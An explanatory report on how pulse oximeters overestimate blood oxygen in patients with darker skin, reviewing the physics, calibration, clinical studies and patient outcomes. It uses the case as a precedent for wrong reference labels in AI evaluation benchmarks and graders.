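# Pulse-oximeter skin-tone bias as a precedent for wrong reference labels in AI evaluation

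## Reference standards, answer keys and how a pulse oximeter works

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually for a fingertip, that uses light to estimate the percentage of hemoglobin in a person's arteries that is carrying oxygen. Hemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen from the lungs to the rest of the body. The estimate, called SpO2, is usually 95% or above in a healthy person. Staff in operating rooms and intensive care units rely on it all day, and many people bought oximeters for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic.

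Suppose a patient's oximeter shows an oxygen saturation of 94%, but a laboratory test of arterial blood drawn at the same moment shows 87%. On many wards, staff would only recheck a reading of 94% later, while 87% is a reason to act immediately. Anyone comparing the two numbers has to decide which one to use as the standard for judging the other.

### What counts as the true value

When a pulse oximeter and a laboratory blood test disagree, the formal rule in medicine is to trust the blood test. The test measures SaO2, the oxygen saturation of arterial blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews oximeters for medical use before they go on sale, treats SaO2 as the gold standard in *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. SaO2 is therefore a *reference standard*, a measurement or label that people treat as true when they test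 something else against it.

The laboratory technique is co-oximetry. A co-oximeter also uses light, but it shines several wavelengths through a blood sample, so the light doesn't pass through skin. The "co" stands for carbon monoxide. According to NPS MedicineWise's *Oximetry*, the machine can distinguish four forms of hemoglobin, including the form bound to carbon monoxide. An ordinary pulse oximeter uses two wavelengths and can distinguish only two forms.

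Even here, someone has to choose a definition of oxygen saturation. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024) distinguishes functional saturation, which counts only hemoglobin able to carry oxygen, from fractional saturation, which counts all hemoglobin. If 80 of 100 units of hemoglobin carry oxygen, 10 are empty and 10 are blocked by carbon monoxide, functional saturation is 80 out of 90, or 89%, and fractional saturation is 80%. Both figures correctly describe the same blood. Oximeters are designed to estimate functional saturation, and FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, names functional SaO2 from a co-oximeter as the reference for accuracy tests. In the rest of this report, SaO2 means functional SaO2 measured this way.

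If the oximeter is used to test for low oxygen, defined as an SaO2 below 88%, then it missed low oxygen in the patient at 87%, which is a *false negative*. A reading of 86% in someone whose blood measures 95% would be a *false positive*. Clinicians call the false negative here *occult hypoxemia*, meaning a dangerously low SaO2 while the oximeter shows an acceptable SpO2. Studies set different cut-offs for "dangerously low" and "acceptable", so their rates are not always comparable.

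In daily practice, though, the doctor in the example would probably never have drawn the blood. An arterial puncture is invasive and gives a single reading, while the clip gives continuous readings at almost no cost. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, write that oximetry has largely replaced blood gas analysis in many clinical settings, unless staff also need to know about carbon dioxide or acidity. Jubran (2015), in *Pulse oximetry*, cites interviews with 551 critical care nurses, 30% of whom thought SpO2 could replace arterial samples when managing intensive care patients. So the oximeter had become a *working reference*, meaning what people treat as true from day to day, whatever the formal reference standard is. Yet according to the FDA, none of the oximeters legally on the US market in early 2024 had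 clearance for diagnosing low blood oxygen, only for measuring saturation noninvasively.

### From light to a percentage

A pulse oximeter's clip holds two small lamps and a light sensor, usually on opposite sides of the finger. One lamp emits red light at 660 nanometers and the other emits infrared at 940. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared and lets more red through, while hemoglobin without oxygen does the reverse. This difference also makes arterial blood look bright red and venous blood darker.

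Skin, bone and veins absorb most of the light lost in a finger, and they absorb about the same amount from one instant to the next. Arteries swell with every heartbeat, so the light reaching the sensor dips slightly with each pulse. Al-Halawani and colleagues put this pulsing part at 2–5% of the total absorption. The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi realized that it was enough to isolate the arteries, and presented the method at a conference in Osaka in 1974.

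At each wavelength the oximeter splits the signal into the pulsing part, which engineers label AC, and the steady part, DC. It divides the first by the second, and then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC660 / DC660) / (AC940 / DC940)

Oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin, by about one percentage point on average, even though dividing by DC should cancel the effect of melanin, the pigment in skin. The division should cancel anything that dims the light by a constant share. If a darker finger lets through half as much red light, the pulsing and steady red signals both halve, and their ratio stays the same. The FDA acknowledges that this cancellation appears to be insufficient.

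The device then has to turn R into a percentage. The more oxygen in the blood, the smaller R is. Moon, Daino and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse Oximetry*, give the general form of the conversion as a polynomial,

SpO2 = a0 + a1·R + a2·R² + …

with constants that differ from device to device. They also note that an R of 1 comes out at about 85%. A rough textbook version, SpO2 = 110 − 25R, is good enough to show the scale of things. It turns an R of 0.64 into 94% and an R of 0.92 into 87%. A shift of 0.04 in R moves the display by a whole point.

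Where do the constants come from? One might hope to get them from physics. The size of the pulse at one wavelength, as a fraction of the steady light, is roughly ε × ΔC × l, where ε is how strongly the blood absorbs that color, ΔC is the extra hemoglobin that arrives with the beat, and l is the distance the light travels through the tissue. Dividing red by infrared gets rid of ΔC and leaves

R = (ε660 · l660) / (ε940 · l940)

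The ε values depend on saturation because blood at saturation S absorbs light as a mixture: ε = S·ε(oxygenated) + (1 − S)·ε(deoxygenated). One could solve for S with simple algebra if the red and infrared path lengths were equal, but tissue scatters the two kinds of light differently, and the device cannot measure how far each traveled inside a given finger. Moon and colleagues note that applying the simple absorption law directly gives saturations that are much too high.

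### The calibration curve

Manufacturers therefore skip the derivation and measure the relation between R and SaO2 in people. They recruit healthy volunteers, lower the oxygen in the air they breathe, record R from the clip, and sample arterial blood at the same time. *Reflective oxygen saturation monitoring at hypothenar* describes a small example from a military hospital in Beijing, where researchers building an oximeter into a glove fitted their curve to ten nonsmokers aged 18 to 31 and checked it on ten others aged 20 to 28. The FDA draft guidance likewise recommends keeping the people whose data produced the calibration curve out of the accuracy test, for the same reason that machine-learning developers keep test data out of training.

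An oximeter's readings are all based on those blood samples. A reading of 94% means that the patient's R matches the value found in volunteers whose SaO2 was about 94%. It is a prediction about the patient based on a handful of other people, most of them young and none of them ill. The curve has little data behind it below 70%, because researchers do not usually lower volunteers' oxygen saturation any further. According to NPS MedicineWise, the machines need no regular calibration by the operator, so ward staff do not recheck the curve.

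The prediction holds only if the relation between R and SaO2 is the same in the patient as it was in the volunteers. According to Al-Halawani and colleagues, this depends on the path lengths. The stored table assumes that their ratio is constant from person to person, but melanin can change both how much light the skin absorbs and the route the light takes. The FDA briefing raises another possibility. The red lamp emits a narrow band of wavelengths around 660 nanometers, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that gets through dark skin may be slightly redder than the light the lamp emitted. The right curve would then depend on the patient's skin, and the display would not show either effect.

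### Random, systematic and differential error

An oximeter can make several kinds of error, with different consequences. Suppose five patients all have an SaO2 of exactly 88%, and an oximeter reads 85, 91, 88, 86 and 90. Four of the readings are wrong, but their average is still 88. This is *random error*. If every reading were two points higher, the average would be 90, and the device would also have *systematic error*. Taking more readings would not bring the average back to 88. A third device might have only random error in lighter-skinned patients but read three points higher in darker-skinned patients, showing 88, 94, 91, 89 and 93 when their SaO2 is also 88%. Systematic error whose size or direction differs between groups is called *differential error*.

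Regulators summarize these errors in one figure, the accuracy root mean square, or A_RMS. Testers take the difference between SpO2 and SaO2 for every pair of measurements, square it, average the squares across all patients and take the square root. A_RMS combines both kinds of error, since its square is the square of the average error plus the variance around it. In the example, A_RMS is 2.3 points for the first group and 3.8 for the second. The FDA has recommended a figure below 3 for ordinary finger clips. If one measurement in five comes from the second group, the pooled figure is 2.6 and the device meets the recommendation.

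A modest difference between two groups' average errors can go with a very large difference in how often a pulse oximeter misses something dangerous. NIH MedlinePlus Magazine's *Getting an accurate read on pulse oximeters* tells home users that a reading of 90% generally means a true value between 86% and 94%. An average overestimate of three points is within that margin, but it makes larger errors, such as the seven-point overestimate in the opening example, much more common. If errors were purely random and bell-shaped, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, a reading would be seven or more points too high about once in a hundred times. With the same scatter around an average overestimate of three points, this would happen about nine times in a hundred.

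### The same parts in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is also a comparison against a reference. Its developers assemble *items*, which may be exam questions, programming tasks or requests that a model should refuse. The *system under test*, often a language model, produces an output for each item. A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the output counts as correct or safe. The grader bases that decision on a *label*, the recorded right answer or verdict for the item. The *score* is usually the share of items the system got right. People in the field call the set of labels "ground truth", although some of them may be wrong.

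In an oximeter's accuracy test, an item is one volunteer at one moment, the oximeter is the system under test, SaO2 is the label and A_RMS is the score. On the ward, the oximeter's reading, SpO2, becomes the label. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient looks short of oxygen, and the oximeter reads 94%. The nurse's judgment is now under test. If the patient's SaO2 is actually 87%, the nurse was right but will conclude that the judgment was wrong.

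Labels in AI evaluations come from several sources, the most familiar being an *answer key* written by experts. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote each question and recorded the correct option. Grading then only requires comparing a model's choice with the key, so the accuracy of the grades depends on the key being correct.

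Programming tasks often have no single right answer to store, so developers run tests instead. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project, lets it change the code, and then runs a set of the project's tests to decide whether the change passes or fails. A test suite produces a false negative when it is too narrow and rejects a good repair, and a false positive when it is too loose and accepts a bad one.

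Human ratings are a third source of reference labels. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. That vote is the label, but it records the visitor's preference, and the preferred answer may not be the accurate one.

Model graders have become more common because human graders are slow and expensive. HarmBench, which measures whether models go along with harmful requests, passes each reply to a second language model that its developers trained to judge whether the reply carries out the harmful request. This grader resembles the oximeter more closely than the other three do because it is a cheap, automatic instrument. Its developers tuned it to agree with a more expensive reference, human judgment, on a limited sample and then used it far beyond that sample.

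Some of these sources are easier to check than others. A chemist can check a disputed answer in a chemistry key by looking it up or, in principle, by running the experiment. It is much less clear what could check a verdict that a reply was "harmful" in the way an arterial blood sample checks a pulse oximeter.

Reference labels can be wrong, just as SpO2 readings can, and wrong labels do turn up in widely used AI evaluations. Random mistakes may blur a comparison between two models, while mistakes that lean toward one model's habits could reverse it. Wrong labels may also go unnoticed. A nurse who doubted the 94% reading might clip a second oximeter to another finger, but it could well show 94% too, because it has the same two lamps and a calibration curve from similar volunteers. This is *shared error*, the same mistake in the reference and in whatever it is checked against, and it looks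 like confirmation. The patient's low oxygen came to light only because somebody drew blood. It is harder to tell whether wrong labels can be found using an evaluation's existing data, or only with an independent measurement like the blood test, than to tell how they affect scores.

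## What the oximeter got wrong, for whom and by how much

### How melanin shifts the reading

Some experimental evidence now supports the FDA briefing's suggestion that dark skin makes the light passing through it slightly redder. The red lamp in an ordinary oximeter is a light-emitting diode (LED) whose wavelengths can span more than 80 nanometers. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, explain that dividing the pulsing signal by the steady one would cancel melanin's effect only if the pigment absorbed all those wavelengths equally, which it doesn't.

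A shift of even a few nanometers matters because hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs noticeably less light at slightly longer red wavelengths. The red pulse is then weaker than it would be at the wavelength used for calibration, so R is too small and the displayed saturation is too high. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs little red light anywhere in the band, so a patient at 99% gets nearly the same reading with or without the shift, but the error grows as the patient's oxygen falls. A similar shift in the infrared changes little because both forms of hemoglobin have fairly flat absorption curves there.

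Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, tested this explanation with nail polish that shifted the center of the red light by about 7 nanometers. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers at eight saturation levels and, at each one, took one reading through a clear glass slide and one through a painted slide. A standard LED oximeter read higher through the painted slide, and the gap widened at low saturations. A laser prototype gave the same readings through both slides, as the theory predicts for a red laser that emits a band less than 1 nanometer wide.

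The same team then had nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin breathe air with less and less oxygen while wearing both kinds of device. On average, a Medtronic LED oximeter read 1.0 point too high in the light-skinned volunteers and 3.3 points too high in the dark-skinned ones. A Masimo LED oximeter read 2.3 points too high in the light-skinned group and 3.1 in the dark-skinned group. The laser prototypes averaged within 0.3 points of the blood test in both groups. Eighteen people is a small sample, and four of the five authors worked for Zynex Monitoring Solutions, the company that owns the prototype. The nail-polish test is better evidence for the mechanism because only the slide changed between readings. However, polish on glass is a rough stand-in for melanin in living skin.

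Hampshire pigs have dark and light patches side by side, so one living animal can supply both skin tones with the same blood flowing under each. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) put matching oximeters on the two kinds of patch, lowered each pig's oxygen saturation from 100% to about 70%, and took around ten arterial samples on the way down. As oxygen fell, R rose less steeply under dark skin. The difference came from the red pulsing signal, while the infrared signal hardly changed.

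The rough textbook conversion, SpO2 = 110 − 25R, shows how a flatter slope affects the display. At a saturation of 98%, R is 0.48. A fall to 80% should raise R by 0.72, to 1.20. If pigment cut that rise by a tenth (an invented figure), R would reach only 1.13 and the display would show 82%. At a true saturation of 90%, the same proportional cut would add less than one point to the reading.

The pig experiment had only two animals and six usable comparisons. The device also measured light reflected from the skin, while most finger clips measure light that has passed through. The team kept the lamps equally bright on light and dark patches, so the signal from the dark ones was weaker to begin with. Still, both experiments trace the error to the red light, though they don't show whether the shift in wavelength explains all of it. Putcha and colleagues think that pigmented skin also scatters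 more red light, which a laser would not prevent.

The size of the error also depends on whose blood samples were used to fit the calibration curve. According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin. A curve fitted mostly to dark-skinned volunteers would instead read too low in light-skinned patients. Melanin also seems to add random error. It forms uneven clusters in the skin, so a slight movement of the clip changes how much pigment the light passes through.

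### Low oxygen behind an acceptable reading

Researchers had been reporting the error since 1987, but most of the large clinical studies came after a 2020 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Sjoding's team searched two sets of hospital records for oximeter readings and arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other. The records covered adults receiving oxygen at the university's hospital from January to July 2020 and intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The team kept only blood tests that also reported the forms of hemoglobin that cannot carry oxygen, to make sure that a co-oximeter had measured SaO2 directly.

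They then took the readings between 92% and 96%, a range that would worry few clinicians, and counted how often SaO2 was actually below 88%. At Michigan, it was below 88% for 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) in Black patients and 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) in White patients. In the multicenter records, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation barely changed the Michigan figures. VUMC News' *skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (2022) describes a similar threefold difference among 1,024 ventilated patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

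The 11.7% is the share of acceptable oximeter readings taken when oxygen was actually low, not the share of low-oxygen episodes that the oximeter missed. It depends partly on how common low oxygen is in the group. Suppose a device misses one in five episodes of low oxygen in every group and never gives a false alarm. If 100 of 1,000 blood tests in one group show low oxygen, the device gives acceptable readings for 20 of those and for the other 900, so about 2.2% of its acceptable readings are wrong. If 200 of 1,000 tests in another group show low oxygen, 40 of 840 acceptable readings are wrong, or 4.8%, even though the device works equally well in both groups.

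Sjoding's team also estimated how often the oximeter would give a lower reading to a patient with low oxygen than to a patient without it. They put this at 84% of the time among Black patients and 89% among White patients. Unlike the team's other results, this measure doesn't depend on how many patients have low oxygen, so it points to a real difference in how well the device worked.

Most hospital patients are not in intensive care, and the bias might have been limited to the very sick. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, therefore studied patients on ordinary wards in the Veterans Health Administration, the hospital system for former US military personnel. They used 30,039 pairs of oximeter readings and blood tests from 2013 to 2019. Among oximeter readings of 92% or higher, which they counted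 as acceptable, SaO2 was below 88% for 19.6% of readings in Black patients and 15.6% in White patients. The gap is much narrower than Sjoding's, but it remained when they kept only pairs taken within two minutes of each other, so the delay between reading and blood test probably doesn't explain it.

The *level* of these rates is harder to trust. It would be surprising if one in six acceptable readings on an ordinary ward came from a patient with dangerously low oxygen, and the records did not show whether a co-oximeter had measured SaO2. Valbuena and colleagues also estimated that Black patients had 573,000 more instances of occult hypoxemia over the seven years than they would have had if oximeters had worked as well for them as for White patients. They assumed that the rate in readings with a paired blood test also held for the 54 million acceptable readings in the records, nearly all of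 which had no paired test. Staff drew arterial blood fewer than twice per thousand patient-days, presumably from the patients who worried them most, so the true number could be far lower.

Staff took two pairs of measurements from veterans on about 3,000 patient-days. When the first pair agreed closely and a later oximeter reading was 92%, the chance of occult hypoxemia was 2.7% for White patients and 12.9% for Black patients. The figure for Black patients is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from below zero to 29%. Still, the result gives clinicians no reason to assume that an oximeter will stay accurate for the rest of the day after one close match.

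### EXAKT: measuring skin as well as blood

All of these studies relied on hospital records, including for the patient's race, and none measured skin tone. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) took both measurements specifically for their study, EXAKT. They tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had given COVID-19 patients to use at home.

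The team needed arterial blood and could not ethically wait for people at home to run short of oxygen, so it recruited 903 ventilated adults in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024, deliberately including a high share of people with darker skin. These patients already had a catheter in an artery for routine tests. Just before a routine sample, staff put two of the study oximeters on fingers of the same hand, recorded the readings once they settled, and drew the blood at once. A co-oximeter then measured functional SaO2 in the sample. This produced 5,656 blood measurements and 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. Doctors used a separate oximeter to make decisions about care, so the test readings could not influence treatment.

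To measure skin tone, the researchers held a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected color, against the back of each patient's hand four times. They converted the skin's lightness and yellowness into a single number, the *individual typology angle*, which is high for light skin and negative for dark skin. The main comparisons are between a typical light-skinned patient at 46° and a typical dark-skinned patient at −44°.

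At the same SaO2, the five devices read an average of 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for dark-skinned patients than for light-skinned patients, which is well within the error margin that manufacturers quote. The program told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, so the researchers also counted how often a device showed more than 94% when SaO2 was 92% or lower. Depending on the device, this false negative rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. On individual devices, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin.

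These ranges also show how much the choice of device matters, since the best device for dark skin missed fewer cases than the worst device for light skin. False alarms, in which the oximeter showed low oxygen and the blood test didn't, became less common as skin got darker. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin.

All five devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. A patient at 98% might get a reading of 96%. If dark skin raises that reading by a point, it moves closer to the true value. But for a patient at 89% whose reading is already 91%, the same extra point increases the error. The researchers found no clear pattern across skin tones in A_RMS, the single accuracy figure used to approve oximeters, because random error made up most of it and the shift due to skin tone sometimes reduced the error and sometimes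 increased it.

The patients in EXAKT were critically ill. Many critically ill people have poor blood flow to the fingers, which seems to make the skin-tone error worse, so the effect might be smaller in people using the same devices at home. Only 16% of the blood samples had an SaO2 of 92% or lower, and only 95 of the 5,656 were below 88%, so the estimates for severe occult hypoxemia are imprecise.

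### How a small shift multiplies missed cases

A 1.5-point shift in an oximeter's average error can more than triple the number of missed cases. If the device raises an alarm at 94% or below, it misses a patient whose true SaO2 is 91% only when it reads more than 3 points too high. If its errors are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, that takes an error of more than 1.5 standard deviations, which happens about 7% of the time. If the device instead reads 1.5 points high on average, random error only has to supply the other 1.5 points, or 0.75 standard deviations, which happens about 23% of the time.

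The change raises A_RMS only slightly, from √(0 + 4) = 2.0 to √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5, and both figures are below the FDA's limit of 3 for finger clips.

The same shift reduces false alarms. For a patient whose true saturation is a healthy 96%, the unbiased device reads 94% or below about 16% of the time, while the device with the 1.5-point upward bias does so about 4% of the time.

Real devices don't start from an average error of zero, and the starting point changes the result a good deal. The table shows three imaginary devices, each with 1.5 points added for dark skin, using the same patients, alarm and random error as before.

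| Average error (light → dark skin) | Missed cases (light → dark skin) | A_RMS (light → dark skin) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 → +0.5 | 2% → 11% | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| 0 → +1.5 | 7% → 23% | 2.0 → 2.5 |
| +1.5 → +3.0 | 23% → 50% | 2.5 → 3.6 |

With the device in the top row, dark-skinned patients have over four times as many missed cases, even though their A_RMS is slightly better. The device in the bottom row has the smallest ratio between the groups, about 2.2, but the largest gap in the number of patients missed. Similarly, the highest miss rates in EXAKT, 62.2% and 26.9%, differ by a factor of only 2.3 but by 35 missed cases per hundred.

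Benner and colleagues ran a similar calculation with published averages for hospital oximeters. These had an average error of 0.44 points in White patients and 1.16 in Black patients, whose errors were also somewhat more scattered. For a reading of 94%, their model gives a 7% chance of occult hypoxemia in a White patient and 14% in a Black patient. Over the whole range of acceptable readings, the chance was 2.1 times as high in Black patients as in White patients, close to the ratio of 1.84 in pooled clinical data. The model doesn't account for how common low oxygen is in each group, so the close match may be partly luck.

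### Studies that found little or nothing

Some evidence seems to point the other way. In EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, oximeters usually read too low. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports a median error of −1.7 points, which was negative in every skin-tone group. After adjustment, readings were only 0.5 points higher in dark skin than in light.

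EquiOx conflicts with EXAKT less than it seems to, because the median saturation in EquiOx was 98%, in the range where EXAKT's devices also read too low. In Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025), Carolyn Hendrickson, who led EquiOx, said that readings that are too low protect patients against missed hypoxemia, and that patients with dark skin had less of that protection. She expected the differences to be larger at lower saturations, but the study had too few patients in that range to measure how much larger.

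EXAKT also cites a study of 400 hospital patients that found no effect of skin tone. *A multicentre prospective observational study comparing arterial blood gas values* (Pilcher, Ploen and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeters with blood tests in Australia and New Zealand. No patient with a reading of 92% or higher had an SaO2 below 90%, which is a good result for the oximeters. But the researchers graded skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and only one patient was in the two darkest steps. They say they could not evaluate dark skin. The study is good evidence about light and medium skin, but it can't show whether oximeters work as well on dark skin, which is the question people cite it for.

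*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) is harder to dismiss. It analyzed 7,183 pairs of measurements from 39 Black and 36 White volunteers whose oxygen saturation had been lowered in steps to 70%. The average error was −0.20 points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White volunteers. None of the Black volunteers had occult hypoxemia by Sjoding's definition. Barker and Wilson were Masimo's chief science officer and chief medical officer, and the data came from the company's own laboratory. They credit the result to extra signal processing and to calibrating on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people.

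Barker and Wilson also raise fair objections to the hospital-record studies. Most of those studies didn't identify the brand of oximeter, and blood oxygen can change a lot in ten minutes. But Barker and Wilson tested healthy volunteers sitting still with warm hands, which is about as easy as an oximeter test can be, as they partly concede. Pologe and colleagues also tested healthy volunteers and found that a Masimo device read 0.8 points higher in dark skin than in light, and more than 2 points too high in both groups. That result came from a competitor of Masimo. An independent laboratory would need to test the same model and sensor to resolve the disagreement. The measurement errors in Barker and Wilson's data also failed a statistical test for normality, so the miss rates in the table above are approximations.

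Other results are also reassuring. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*, an article by Shryock (2025), relays the company's announcement that a study of 50 intensive care patients found no occult hypoxemia. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pools more than 10,000 data points for one device from nine studies and finds only one significant difference between dark and light skin, 0.28 points at saturations of 70–80%. Some devices may well have a much smaller error than others. But a study of one good device can't rule out a problem with the rest, just as EXAKT's study of five cheap ones can't show that every hospital monitor is biased.

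Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 studies in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*. Most found that oximeters overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin, but half of the 18 prospective studies found no such error. The reviewers rated 64% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. They could not combine the results into one estimate, partly because the studies used at least five definitions of occult hypoxemia. Only 1.1% of the more than 222,000 participants had a recorded skin tone, so for everyone else the researchers used race or ethnicity.

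### Race as a stand-in for skin tone

An oximeter's light passes through melanin, and a patient's race is a crude guide to how much melanin their skin contains. On the skin-color scale that Barker and Wilson used, volunteers who identified as Black scored from 4 to 9 and those who identified as White scored from 1 to 4, so some people in the two groups had the same score. In EquiOx, 21% of patients identified as Black, but only 14% of all patients had dark skin as measured by spectrophotometer, and more than half had medium skin.

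If melanin alone causes the error, sorting patients by race makes the difference look smaller than it is. But race can also bring in other differences between groups, such as poor circulation or the brand of oximeter their hospital bought, and these could push the result either way. In EquiOx, readings relative to the blood test were about 1 point higher in both Black and Asian patients than in White patients, while the gap between dark and light skin was only half as large. This hints at other causes, because pigment alone should produce a larger gap by skin tone than by race, although the figures come from separate analyses and the dark-skinned group was small. *Utility of Skin Tone on Pulse Oximetry in Critically Ill Patients* (Hao, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) also found differences in performance, especially in darker skin, but left open how much of the error comes from skin tone and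 how much from other factors.

Measuring the skin helps, but it isn't perfect either. EXAKT's researchers measured the back of the hand, while the clip goes on a fingertip. Pologe and colleagues point out that in people with dark skin, the finger is often much darker just behind the nail than beneath it. Two clips on the same hand can therefore send their light through quite different amounts of melanin.

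### What happened to patients

A reading that is too high can delay treatment that depends on a threshold. Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for oxygen at home when saturation is low enough, and Putcha and colleagues note that it now accepts an oximeter reading as proof. A patient whose true saturation is below the cut-off but whose oximeter reads above it could be turned down. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) summarizes work by two teams that found delays in recognizing low oxygen and eligibility for treatment among hospital patients, including those with COVID-19.

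*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of what happened to such patients afterward. It used the first blood test from each of 87,971 hospital stays in which the oximeter showed at least 88%. SaO2 was below 88% in about 7% of Black patients' stays and 5% of White patients' stays. Patients with this hidden low oxygen had more organ failure a day later, scoring 7.2 on a standard scale, compared with 6.3 for the others. Among Black patients, 20.6% of those with hidden low oxygen died in the hospital, compared with 14.7% of those without it. Among White patients, the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. Hidden low oxygen was still associated with death after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and organ failure at the time of the test.

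The misreadings may not have caused the extra 6 or 11 deaths per hundred patients, because the comparison group consisted of patients whose oxygen was not low. Low oxygen is dangerous in itself and often a sign of severe illness, so patients with low oxygen might have died more often even if the oximeter had been right. To isolate the effect of the misreadings, one would compare patients with equally low SaO2 whose oximeters did and did not show it. Wong and colleagues had excluded every reading below 88%, so they had no patients whose oximeters showed the low oxygen. There is also a selection problem. White patients had an arterial blood test in 5.6% of hospital stays and Black patients in 2.8%, and the Black patients who were tested may have been a different mix of patients.

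Zhang and colleagues tried to get at cause directly. Their question was whether the oxygen measurements themselves change how doctors use invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. Race could be linked to ventilation in many ways, for example through other illnesses or the way doctors treat people. To separate out one path, they compared two averages:

effect = E[Y for Black patients] − E[Y for the same patients, with oxygen measurements as if they were White]

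Y is either the chance of ventilation or its length in hours. The second average is counterfactual, meaning nobody observes it. The researchers estimated it from records of 37,222 intensive care stays in a national database and 4,897 at a Boston hospital, leaving the patients' other test results unchanged.

They found that this path had almost no effect on whether patients went on a ventilator (−0.21 percentage points in the national data and −0.46 in Boston). It did lengthen ventilation for Black patients, by 2.3 hours nationally and 7.4 hours in Boston. Doctors may consider much more than the oximeter when deciding whether to ventilate, so a misleading reading may do less harm at that point than the earlier studies implied.

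The estimates depend on assumptions that no data can fully check, mainly that nothing unrecorded affects both the oxygen measurements and the other test results. Circulation could easily affect both. The "oxygen measurements" in the formula also include SaO2 itself, so the 7.4 hours mixes the oximeter's error with real differences in patients' blood oxygen and is not a measure of harm from the device.

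Both studies also included only patients who had an arterial blood test. That leaves out everyone whose doctors saw an acceptable reading and trusted it, the patients for whom a false reading would have had the most influence. Better statistics can't make up for their absence. Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which only 1.1% of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition in which low oxygen is common, had their arterial blood tested.

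## Why the error persisted for thirty years after it was reported

Researchers published evidence of the skin-tone error in the late 1980s, but many doctors first heard of it after December 2020. Clinicians mostly took the oximeter's reading (SpO2) as true, although hospitals also held thousands of blood tests that could have shown them the error. The oximeter's use as the reference standard therefore doesn't fully explain why the error persisted.

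### What researchers had published by 2007

*A clinical evaluation of the accuracy of the Nellcor N-100* (Cecil, Thorpe and Fibuch, 1988) was an early report of the error. It compared readings from two hospital oximeters with arterial blood measurements in 152 patients. One oximeter was significantly less accurate in patients with dark skin, according to a review by Cabanas, Fuentes-Guajardo and colleagues (2022), *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*. Some histories, such as Plaisime's *Undiagnosed and Undertreated* (2023), date the report to 1987.

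In 1990 the lung specialists Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin published a study of patients on ventilators, which they revisit in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (Tobin and Jubran, 2022). The oximeters' average error was around 2 points in White patients and more than 3 in Black patients. Jubran and Tobin also tested the practice of adjusting a patient's oxygen until the oximeter shows 92%. They counted the patient as safe if the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood was above 60 millimeters of mercury, which corresponds to a saturation of roughly 90%. The 92% target was safe for 91.7% of White patients but only 50% of Black patients, much the same finding that drew wide attention thirty years later.

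*Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) tested 33 young Black men as they pedaled exercise bikes and breathed gas mixtures that simulated different altitudes. A Biox ear oximeter read 2.1 percentage points too high at simulated sea level and 9.8 points too high at a simulated 4,000 meters, where the men's true saturation averaged between 75% and 84%.

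The best-controlled early evidence came from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus, 2005), 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin wore oximeters from three manufacturers while the laboratory lowered their blood oxygen. At a true saturation of 60–70%, the devices read an average of 3.6 points too high in dark skin and 0.4 points too high in light skin. The difference between dark and light skin was significant at every saturation tested with the Nellcor device, but only below 70% with the Nonin device. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (Feiner and colleagues, 2007), from the same laboratory, confirmed the error in 36 volunteers using both clip-on and adhesive sensors.

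All of these teams compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements, the formal reference standard. The oximeter never had that status, and researchers who used the arterial measurements could see the problem.

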